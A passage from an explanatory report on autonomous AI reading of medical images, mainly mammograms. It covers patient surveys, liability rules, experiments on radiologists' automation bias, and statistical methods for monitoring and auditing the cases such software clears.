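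*Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ongena et al., 2021) surveyed 922 women in the Netherlands, aged 16 to 75, from a panel chosen to represent the population. About 78% agreed that a human check was necessary. Views were more divided on letting software select which mammograms get a second reading, with 42% against and 32% in favour. Separate questions asked whether the developer and the radiologist should be responsible for errors, and the most common answer to each was "neither agree nor disagree".

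Survey answers also depend on how researchers describe the technology. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments, but 65% said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening.

Surveys like these measure first reactions, and the Dutch one predates PRAIM and the first certificate for autonomous mammogram reporting. Women might answer differently if they knew that in PRAIM, radiologists recalled 68 women for every cancer they found among the mammograms tagged as normal. Some might accept that no radiologist reads their mammogram if it spares them a needless recall, while others might risk the recall for the chance of finding a cancer. Deliberative research, in which participants hear and discuss evidence before giving their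 views, suits this kind of choice better than a poll.

Patients may also want to know when software has read their film. Brady and colleagues recommend telling patients that AI is in use. Kotter and colleagues leave open whether consent to AI should be part of the usual consent for an examination or separate from it. A screening programme could offer women the option of a human reader. If one woman in ten chose it, the programme would lose roughly a tenth of the expected time savings.

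### Who answers for a missed cancer?

Suppose software reports a chest X-ray as normal, and a year later a scan shows lung cancer where the X-ray had a faint shadow. To win a negligence claim, the patient generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the delay made the outcome worse.

If a radiologist had read the film, the main issue would be whether a competent radiologist would have noticed the shadow. If nobody had read it, the patient could argue that the hospital had been careless in choosing, installing or monitoring the software. The patient could also claim that the manufacturer had sold a defective product.

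Professional guidance mainly covers cases where a physician makes the decision. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' draft guidance, radiologists are legally responsible for interpreting images whether or not they have used AI. The American College of Radiology holds that practices and their physicians are ultimately responsible and liable for the care physicians provide under their oversight.

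The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, published guidance in 2024 that holds physicians responsible for their use of AI and for harm that results. Under the guidance, physicians should be able to explain why they followed an AI recommendation and should record the reason if they depart from one.

This is reasonable when the physician has examined the image and could have disagreed, but much less fair for autonomous reports. In the earlier example, where a hospital's software clears 1,630 films and 30 of them are abnormal, the supervising radiologist would be answerable for 30 wrong reports without having had a chance to correct them.

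The AMA's policy is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. Under this policy, developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and should carry suitable insurance. An organisation should be liable if it requires physicians to use a system in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk. The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from these rules, but at least one manufacturer has accepted the principle. The company behind IDx-DR takes responsibility for its software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance.

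Other organisations have not settled who should be liable. Brady and colleagues wrote that liability may extend beyond the clinician to the developer and the hospital. The Royal College of Radiologists wants a national discussion of several models, including liability shared between manufacturers and hospitals, and sole liability for the manufacturer when AI works autonomously. It also wants the discussion to cover cases where a doctor might be negligent for not using AI.

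### Should liability follow the role?

One possible rule is that the manufacturer is liable for errors when the system decides on its own, and the clinician is liable when the system only advises. The manufacturer chose the training data, tested the software, and usually sets the limits within which a hospital can adjust it. A radiologist who only sees monthly figures cannot prevent a particular miss. Liability also gives the manufacturer a financial reason to reduce wrong reports or to restrict the software to patients for whom it works well.

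Figures from PRAIM suggest what this might cost. Radiologists detected 45 cancers among 262,055 tagged mammograms. If nobody had found these cancers and each had led to a payment of €200,000 (an invented figure), the total would be €9 million, or about €34 per tagged mammogram. If only one in ten had led to such a payment, the cost would be about €3.40 per tagged mammogram. The proportion of missed cancers that lead to successful claims could therefore decide whether autonomous reading saves money.

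The rule has a weakness if it relies on the product's label. A manufacturer could avoid liability by calling its software advisory, even if it knows its customers allow only a few seconds to check each draft. The radiologist would then be liable for decisions that the software had in effect made. Courts and insurers would therefore need to look at how the hospital uses the software.

Making the manufacturer solely liable would also give the hospital less reason to be careful. A hospital might use software intended for outpatients on emergency patients, or ignore a warning that a new scanner had reduced the software's accuracy, and the manufacturer cannot control either. A fairer rule would make the manufacturer liable for errors within the intended use, and the hospital liable for using the software on the wrong patients or failing to monitor it. Clinicians would still be liable for decisions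 they made after a real opportunity to examine the case.

In the United States, a patient's ability to sue a device's manufacturer may depend on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval. If an autonomous X-ray product had premarket approval, a patient might be unable to sue the manufacturer over its design and also have no radiologist to sue. Manufacturers generally do not have this protection for products that enter through 510(k) clearance.

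### European and British liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove claims involving complex software. If a patient has a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that it is likely.

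Manufacturers can be liable for defects caused by their own updates or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety. They cannot exclude liability to an injured patient by contract. If a defect and a radiologist's mistake both contributed to the harm, the mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital.

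Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a missed disease only if its product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. No diagnostic test finds every case, so a manufacturer could argue that software with a stated sensitivity of 99.5% has worked as promised when it misses one abnormal film in 200. The patient whose film it missed might then have no claim against anyone.

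The case would be stronger if the software performed worse than stated. In the earlier example of a hospital with 6,000 abnormal films, software with a sensitivity of 98% would miss 120 instead of the expected 30. Each of the 120 patients could argue that their film had a 75% chance of being among the 90 extra misses. Whether a court would accept this statistical argument may depend on national law, and the patient would still have to show that the delay caused harm.

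A compensation fund could help patients who are harmed when nobody is at fault. The World Health Organization suggests that governments consider such no-fault schemes for AI in healthcare. Because these schemes pay without assigning blame, manufacturers would lose some of their financial incentive to reduce errors unless their contributions depended on each product's error record.

The EU directive does not apply in Great Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes similar strict liability for defective goods, but it is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied without a physical device. A patient harmed by an autonomous report might therefore have to prove negligence.

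The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, consulted in early 2026 on a draft legal statement about harm caused by AI. According to the draft, AI is not a legal person in English law, so only people or companies can be liable, and courts can apply ordinary negligence principles. The statement is not binding, though English courts have relied on the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets.

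In England, a patient harmed in an NHS hospital normally sues the trust, not the individual doctor. The trust's contract with the manufacturer largely determines whether the trust can then recover any damages it pays, which is one reason the National Commission's recommended contract terms matter.

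## Does a clinician's review catch the machine's errors?

Clinicians who review the output of diagnostic software catch some of its errors, but the software can make them less likely to see what it has missed. In a 2026 experiment, mammogram readers using the software found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than they had found six weeks earlier, when they read without it. Review can still improve diagnosis overall, because the software may flag other cancers that the readers would have overlooked.

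Most guidance treats review of each case as the main protection. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), calls clinical judgement "the primary safeguard for patient safety". Brady and colleagues, writing for the five radiology societies, were less confident and warned that automation bias can weaken readers' ability to oversee software.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

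In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the researchers had invented the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the results:

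| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with unaided reading, so the gap includes any benefit from the right advice. Software in routine use should also be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

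*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that inexperienced readers were more likely than experts to follow AI suggestions that made a patient look sicker than they were. Readers at every level were equally susceptible to suggestions that made a patient look healthier, which are the dangerous errors for software that reports cases as normal.

A smaller study of brain scans also found that experts resisted false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans with and without software, which sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without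 the software.

### How radiologists weigh a prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, first released in 2023) tested 227 radiologists on past chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with the patient's clinical history, the software's predictions or both. The researchers did not insert any errors. They judged both the radiologists and the software against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

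The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions, but on average their accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the software did not have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the software when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it was unsure. Confident predictions are usually right, so following them can improve average performance even if it harms the few patients for whom they are wrong. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that radiologists caught the software's confident mistakes.

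Agarwal and colleagues explain the results with a model of how a person combines two pieces of evidence:

log-odds after seeing the prediction = b × (evidence from the software) + d × (the radiologist's own log-odds)

An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both their own reading and the software's prediction, counting only what the prediction adds to that reading. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight close to 1 but gave the software a weight below 1, which was too little. They also treated the software's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came largely from the same image.

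Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20% (odds of 1 to 4). The software's prediction, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by 4. But most of that evidence comes from the shadow the radiologist has already seen, so the new information justifies multiplying by only 1.5, which gives a chance of 27%. A radiologist who gives the software half its apparent weight (b = 0.5) but ignores the overlap multiplies the odds by 2 and arrives at 33%, which is too high even though the radiologist discounted the software.

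The model helps reconcile these results with Dratsch's. Radiologists can trust software too little on average and still be misled by its errors, because any weight they give to bad advice moves them toward the wrong answer.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each film. For one common abnormality, it was usually best to have either the software alone or a radiologist without the software read the film. Even when they assumed that a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, radiologists took part in only 51% of cases. The result applies to an algorithm published in 2019 and to radiologists with little practice using it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that training or longer experience might change the result.

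*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from the same project, so it is not independent confirmation. The data covered 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 diagnostic tasks. The accuracy of the software's prediction indicated whether radiologists would benefit from it, and wrong predictions made their performance worse. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not predict which radiologists would benefit.

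Weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more either, although a simpler analysis would have made it seem that they did. A radiologist who has bad luck on a set of films without AI tends to do better on the same films the second time, with or without help. Yu and colleagues avoided this error by measuring skill on one set of films and benefit on another. A hospital therefore cannot assume that assigning review to senior staff makes it safe.

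### Two mammography experiments from 2026

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes, and six weeks later read the same mammograms with Lunit's software, which marked suspicious areas. The software's errors were real, but the researchers chose the cases so that it was wrong in 28 of the 60, missing 14 cancers and marking 14 normal mammograms. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

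Of the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the median reader found 71% without it and 39% with it. But readers correctly cleared more of the wrongly marked mammograms with the software (39%) than without it (21%).

Automation bias may not explain all of the fall in cancers found. Readers recalled fewer women in both groups of cases in the second round, including women whose mammograms the software had marked, so they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone. All of them used the software in that round, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the order of the rounds. But recalls fell by 32 percentage points for the cancers the software missed and by 18 points in the other group, as one would expect if the absence of a mark reassured the readers.

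The eye-tracking results are consistent with this. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the software and 0.47 times without it. The difference is only 6%, so readers probably also judged what they saw differently. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had limited experience using AI.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes the other experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart, first alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps showing which areas had influenced it. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the software's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

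Without heatmaps, radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before forming an opinion. When they gave their own opinion first, they changed it to match the altered rating in 33.9% of cases. The least experienced radiologists followed it most often, but the most experienced still followed it in nearly a third of cases when they saw it first. Half the mammograms showed cancer and the errors were far more common than in practice, so the researchers do not offer these rates as estimates for routine screening.

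### Tissue slides and drafted reports

Wrong suggestions from AI seem to sway pathologists too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, cites a study in which software improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on difficult cases. In an online experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. They performed better overall with AI, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice.

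Drafted reports are harder to test because a report contains many statements, and an error can be an omission. Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a generative model in routine use at a group of American hospitals, where it drafted reports for nearly 12,000 X-ray examinations. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the examinations and found no difference in clinical accuracy between reports written with and without the drafts.

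That result is encouraging for radiologists who still spend more than two minutes on a report, but it gives little information about a department that allows 48 seconds. The drafts in a sample of 800 may also contain very few serious errors, so a better test of the reviewers would be to plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the radiologists correct.

### Five missed findings in 1,000 cases

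An invented example shows how much the quality of the review matters. Software reads 1,000 cases, of which 50 contain an important finding. It detects 45 of these and misses 5. A radiologist then reviews every case.

| Review | Software's misses that remain | Correct findings the reviewer dismisses | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reviewer catches 80% of the misses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
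| Reviewer, reassured by the software, catches 45% | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Reviewer catches 45% and dismisses 5% of correct findings | 2.75 | 2.25 | 5 |

The reassured reviewer misses almost three times as many findings as the alert one. With the 71% and 39% that Taib and colleagues measured, the totals would be 1.45 and 3.05 missed findings. In the last row, the reviewer misses as many findings as the software alone would, though the review might still be worthwhile if it removed enough false alarms.

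Suppose the same radiologist, reading without software, would detect 85% of the 50 findings and miss 7.5. In every row of the table, the radiologist misses fewer than that. Software can therefore improve a radiologist's overall accuracy even when automation bias is strong, and an experiment limited to the software's errors will measure the harm but not the benefit.

A department also cannot estimate the first column from its radiologists' general accuracy. A radiologist who finds 85% of all abnormalities will probably catch fewer than 85% of those the software misses, because a shadow too faint for the software is often hard for a person to see as well.

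### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause is anchoring, in which a first opinion pulls later judgements towards it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised a reading after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the software had shown them something they had overlooked as that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the software, so they had become surer without necessarily finding anything new in the image.

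Radiologists who focus on one part of an image can also miss something elsewhere in it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into a lung scan. About 83% of the 24 radiologists looking for nodules did not notice it. Software that marks one spot may similarly narrow a reader's search, although marking everything suspicious could widen it.

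Review is probably harder in practice than in these experiments because errors are rarer. In the experiments, wrong advice was common enough for an attentive reader to become suspicious. If software misses 5 findings in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who always agrees that nothing was missed is right 99.5% of the time, which reinforces the habit of agreeing. In the German PRAIM study, cancers were so rare among the mammograms tagged as normal that a radiologist could read such mammograms for a year without finding one.

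There is less evidence on time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists less time for some images. With less time, the pathologists did not abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did abandon one, their errors seemed to be larger.

Loss of skill works more slowly. Clinicians who rely on software may become worse at the unaided reading they need to notice its mistakes. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* argues that trainees are most at risk, because an alert can take away their chance to search an image themselves. The review does not measure this loss, but there is evidence from bowel examinations. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and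 in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

### Where people do better with software

Some experiments show clear gains in accuracy when readers use AI. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a study in which 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations for significant cancer. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. The researchers did not limit the study to cases the software got wrong, so these figures also include all the cases it got right.

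In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists reading mammograms also detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas. Twelve radiologists read 150 screening mammograms, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). The trade site DOTmed reports that low AI scores seemed to reassure them, and they read those cases faster. This saves time when the score is right, but Taib and colleagues saw similar behaviour on missed cancers.

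However, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a pooled analysis of studies of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement when radiologists used software. The Swedish MASAI trial is stronger evidence of benefit in screening practice than any of these reader studies because it followed women to identify cancers that screening had missed.

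Radiologists may also reject software that is right. DOTmed reports that in the study at Capio St Göran Hospital in Stockholm, radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, even though the software's flags were more likely to be cancer. The researchers think this reluctance may hide some of the benefit of AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*.

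Scepticism can be useful when the software is wrong. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read after a human with those who read after software. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from software rather than a human. But final accuracy was lower with the software (80.8% against 85.0%) because the software raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

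Together, these studies suggest that reviewers catch the software's false alarms more reliably than its omissions. A reviewer can examine and reject a spot the software has flagged, but has no reason to look again when the software misses something. Review is therefore weakest when the software reports that nothing is wrong, which is the output that matters most in rule-out.

### What might improve a review

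The most common proposal is for radiologists to read the image before seeing the software's result, but this made little difference in Pesapane's experiment. Radiologists followed the altered rating in 61 of 180 cases when they had read the image first and in 65 of 180 when they had not. The sample is too small to exclude a modest benefit. Recording the first opinion also lets auditors see how often a reader gave up a correct answer.

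Heatmaps roughly halved both figures in the same experiment, to about 17%. By contrast, *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomised study in which biased software reduced clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not restore it. The results may differ because Pesapane's team created the errors by altering the software's rating, so a heatmap from the unaltered model could have conflicted with that rating. When a model makes its own mistake, its heatmap is likely to reflect it. The radiologists also used heatmaps only in the last session, after reading the same mammograms twice before.

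Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the software is. When Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the software's probabilities, uncertain predictions still made the radiologists less accurate. The participants had also seen example predictions during an introduction to the software, so a short briefing is evidently not enough to prevent this. Pesapane recommends longer training on how AI typically fails, but his experiment did not test it.

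Manufacturers could instead reduce omissions by having the software mark more areas. Taib and colleagues want manufacturers to prioritize avoiding missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. But median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Too many marks would use up the time the software is supposed to save.

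A department can also divide the cases between software and radiologists, as Agarwal and colleagues propose, instead of having people check them all. Dutch researchers tested a plan in which software decides on mammograms when it is confident and radiologists read the rest. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that, on more than 40,000 past examinations, the plan cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection rates. The plan avoids the problem of reviewers being reassured by the software's answer, but nobody would look at the mammograms on which the software was confident and wrong.

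## How can people supervise a system whose cases they do not read?

People can supervise an autonomous system by tracking its results at each site, reviewing a sample of the cases it clears, and returning to human reading when the results fall outside set limits. These checks can reveal a large, sudden fault within days. A small rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect, because misses are rare and many are discovered only months or years later.

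### Vara's monitoring system

Vara calls the monitoring system behind its certified mammography product ATMON, short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring. According to Vara, it works as follows:

1. It sets and monitors an operating point for each screening site. This is the threshold that determines which mammograms the software reports as normal.
2. It records every case.
3. It tracks changes in the mammography machines, the computer systems and daily performance.
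4. It tracks how many women the site recalls and how many cancers it finds.
5. It returns the site to full reading by radiologists when any of these signals leaves its limits.

Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, reports that most radiology AI in use lacks robust monitoring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current practice as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback from users, occasional audits and incident reports.

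Outsiders have little information for judging ATMON. Neither Vara's announcement nor its product page gives the limits or says how often the system has returned a site to full reading. Vara writes that most of what it learns from operating its software "stays inside the company".

| Vara's claim | Support from outside the company |
|---|---|
| ATMON draws on seven years of monitoring and 7.2 million readings | None; this is a company figure |
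| ATMON made the certificate for autonomous use possible | A notified body assessed the product, but Vara has not named it |
| Regulators recognised the monitoring system when they certified an earlier product in 2025 | None; this is a company statement |
| ATMON provides the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires | None yet, since the duty applies to medical devices only from August 2028 |
| The software helps radiologists find more cancers | The PRAIM study, which Vara funded, supports this for mammograms that radiologists also read |

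The Next Web pointed out that the notified body was not named and gave the date of the AI Act's duty, and MedTech Dive reported that Vara funded PRAIM. An earlier conference report by Byng, Bunk and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked for Vara, used monitoring data to compare screening with and without the software. Cancer detection was slightly higher with the software, but the difference could have been due to chance. The comparison did not test whether monitoring would catch a failing system.

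Vara also gained its seven years of experience while radiologists were reading the mammograms, and their findings showed when the software had called a cancer normal. In autonomous use, nobody reads the mammograms the software clears, so ATMON does not have this information for the cases where it matters most. Vara's announcement and product page do not mention having radiologists read a sample of the cleared mammograms.

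Vara's product page, *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening*, describes the oversight as "run by us", with findings and decisions reaching customers in review sessions. A manufacturer can combine data from many sites, which a single hospital cannot. But it also has a commercial reason to set wide limits, because every return to full reading makes its product less useful. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that some health professionals worry about vendors "marking their own homework", and gives this as one argument for a national monitoring system. The AI Act also requires hospitals to give their own overseers the authority to act, so a hospital would need to receive warnings immediately rather than at a review session.

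### Thresholds that stop fitting

A threshold that works at one site may not work at another, because mammography machines and their settings affect how an image looks. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that settings varied in ways likely to affect the images, and that one manufacturer's machines were running several software versions at the same time.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography software, which ran in the background at two London screening services from November 2023 to February 2024. Researchers had set its thresholds using mammograms that were about eight years old. After roughly two weeks, they found that the software would have recalled far more women than the first human reader, so they changed the thresholds.

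| | Software, original threshold | First reader, same period | Software, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the software's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After the change, the software narrowly met this target at Service 1, but at Service 2 its recall rate was still more than five points above the first reader's.

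The software could still tell cancers from normal mammograms as well as it had on the older images, by a standard measure. But its threshold was wrong for the new images, partly because the services had newer machines. Even on the older images, the software had recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor.

A routine update can have a similar effect. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, describes a site where the recall rate of breast screening software tripled after an upgrade to the mammography system changed the contrast and processing of the images. A new threshold for that version brought the recall rate back to an acceptable level.

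In both cases, the software flagged too many women, which radiologists would quickly notice from the extra work. A shift in the other direction would be more dangerous in an autonomous system, because the software would clear too many mammograms and the radiologists would notice only that they had fewer to read.

### What daily figures can show

Supervisors can detect such a shift by tracking the share of cases the software clears. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that sets a normal range from past variation and treats results outside it as a breach.

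Suppose a site takes 200 mammograms a day and its software normally clears 57% of them, or 114 (invented figures). If only chance is at work, the standard deviation of the daily number is

√(200 × 0.57 × 0.43) ≈ 7

Limits three standard deviations either side of the average would run from 93 to 135 a day. If a fault raised the share to 65%, the software would clear about 130 a day, and the daily count would usually stay within the limits. Over a week of 1,000 mammograms, however, the limits narrow to about 52% and 62%, so a share of 65% would fall outside them.

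Narrower limits would catch faults sooner but cause more false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, chance alone triggers an alarm about once in 370 checks. A site that checked ten unrelated signals every day would get a false alarm about every 37 days, and each alarm could send all its mammograms back to radiologists. Real figures also vary more than this calculation assumes. The researchers testing Google's software found that the women attending differed greatly from week to week, which made drift harder to detect.

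A hospital can explain an alarm more easily if it knows what changed. Since October 2024, British regulations have required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays, including each program's current version and installation date. The Royal College of Radiologists advises particular vigilance after updates to the AI or the scanners. It lets each hospital decide how large its audits should be and what limits should trigger action, but says that breaching a limit may justify more sampling or temporarily suspending the AI.

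One of the College's suggested signals is how often radiologists disagree with the software. In its hypothetical example, a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits prompts a review. This signal does not exist for films that only the software has read. Nash and colleagues note that discrepancy audits have the same limitation, because they compare different readings of the same film. They propose that radiologists report a random selection of the chest X-rays the software has cleared. They do not think incident reports would be enough, because people report few of the problems with medical devices.

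### How many cleared cases must people re-read?

Rare errors require large audits. If the software misses a cancer in a proportion *p* of the cases it clears, the chance of finding no misses in *n* randomly chosen cleared cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/n, known as the rule of three. If auditors find no misses in 1,000 cases, they can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3 per 1,000.

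Suppose a screening programme wants to show that its software misses fewer than 0.2 cancers per 1,000 cleared mammograms. This target is hypothetical but realistic, since radiologists in PRAIM found 0.17 cancers per 1,000 mammograms tagged as normal. The programme would need to audit 15,000 readings and find no misses. A site that cleared 5,000 mammograms a year would have to re-read all of them for three years.

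Even good software could fail this test. If its true miss rate were 0.05 per 1,000, a quarter of the limit, auditors would have only a 47% chance of finding no misses in 15,000 readings. If they found one miss, they would need about 23,700 readings in total to support the same conclusion.

The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every cancer visible on the mammogram. If they noticed only 60%, the programme would need 25,000 readings. To limit automation bias, a department should mix the sample into the ordinary worklist without marking it.

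Detecting a change in the miss rate is also hard for a single site. The table compares one site with a network of 20 such sites, again using invented numbers.

| | Mammograms cleared in a year | Misses at 0.2 per 1,000 | Misses if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 5,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Network of 20 sites | 100,000 | 20 | 40 |

At the normal rate, the single site would have two or more misses in about 26% of years. If the rate doubled, it would have one miss or none in about 41% of years. The site therefore cannot tell from one year's results which rate applies. The network could set an alarm at 30 misses a year, which it would reach in about 2% of years at the normal rate and 96% of years at the doubled rate.

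These figures assume that someone eventually discovers every miss. If the network re-read only 5% of its cleared mammograms, or 5,000, it would again expect to find one or two misses, so it would need to combine the audit with records of later diagnoses.

A network's total can also obscure a problem at one site. If misses at one site rose from an average of one a year to five, the network's expected total would rise from 20 to 24, which is well within chance variation. Five misses in a year at a site that averages one would be a strong warning, but chance would produce a count that high at one or more of the 20 sites in about 7% of years. Supervisors therefore need to examine both the total and each site's count, and investigate before assuming that the software is at fault.

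The same problem applies to groups of patients. The study of Google's software had two months of data from two services, which was not enough to compare the software's accuracy between groups of women. The study estimated that this would require 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

A department can find more misses in its audit by reading extra cases that the software only just cleared, if misses are more common among them. It would still need a random sample, because the software can also wrongly clear a case by a wide margin.

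Staff can also test the software on stored mammograms with known cancers, much as a laboratory runs control samples. If an update lowered the software's sensitivity from 98% to 94%, misses in a set of 300 such mammograms would rise from about 6 to 18, and staff could see this before using the update on patients. But the stored images would not reveal a problem with a new mammography machine, because they came from the old one.

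### Waiting for later diagnoses

Records of later diagnoses arrive slowly. British women normally attend screening every three years, so the researchers who tested Google's software on past mammograms allowed 39 months for missed cancers to appear. By the time a hospital has such results, it may have updated the software and replaced the mammography machine.

If the number of missed cancers in the network doubled to 40 a year and supervisors took two years to notice, about 40 more women than usual would have had a cancer missed in that time.

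Later diagnoses are also difficult to interpret because some interval cancers were not visible at screening, and no reader could have found them. Suppose the network's 100,000 cleared women normally have 100 interval cancers, 20 of which were visible on the screening mammogram. If the number of visible misses doubled, the total would rise to 120. Chance alone gives the total a standard deviation of about 10, so the increase would suggest a problem but not prove one. Radiologists would have to re-examine the earlier mammograms to identify the visible cancers, preferably with normal mammograms mixed in so that they did not know which women later had cancer.

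In the meantime, supervisors have to rely on indirect signals. They can see recall rates within days and cancer detection rates after patients have had biopsies, but both figures come from mammograms that people read, so they contain little direct information about the ones the AI cleared. A large fault might lower the detection rate noticeably, but one extra missed cancer in 5,000 cleared mammograms would not.

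The five radiology societies suggested comparing several models to get earlier warnings. Stanford HAI describes such a method for software that detects brain bleeds. An autonomous system could use the method to send doubtful cases to a radiologist without waiting for the patient's outcome.

### A plan for prostate MRI

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (2026) describes how a hospital could supervise such a system under European rules. Its example is software that assesses prostate MRI scans together with clinical information. If the software rules out significant cancer with high confidence, its result becomes the final diagnosis. Radiologists read all other scans, including those the software classifies as probably negative.

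The plan is a legal analysis by a team of radiologists, lawyers and AI specialists. They did not test it in a hospital. It divides the supervision among people who already care for these patients:

- Radiologists re-read a random, fixed share of the cleared scans and help review any discrepancies.
- MRI operators check the quality of the images and report faults that could affect the software.
- Urologists and pathologists report significant cancers that they later find in cleared patients.

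The system logs each result with its confidence score, the software version, the scanner settings and the time. Staff record when they override a result and why. If new clinical information leads a doctor to send a cleared scan to a radiologist, the hospital keeps the original result with the reason for the referral.

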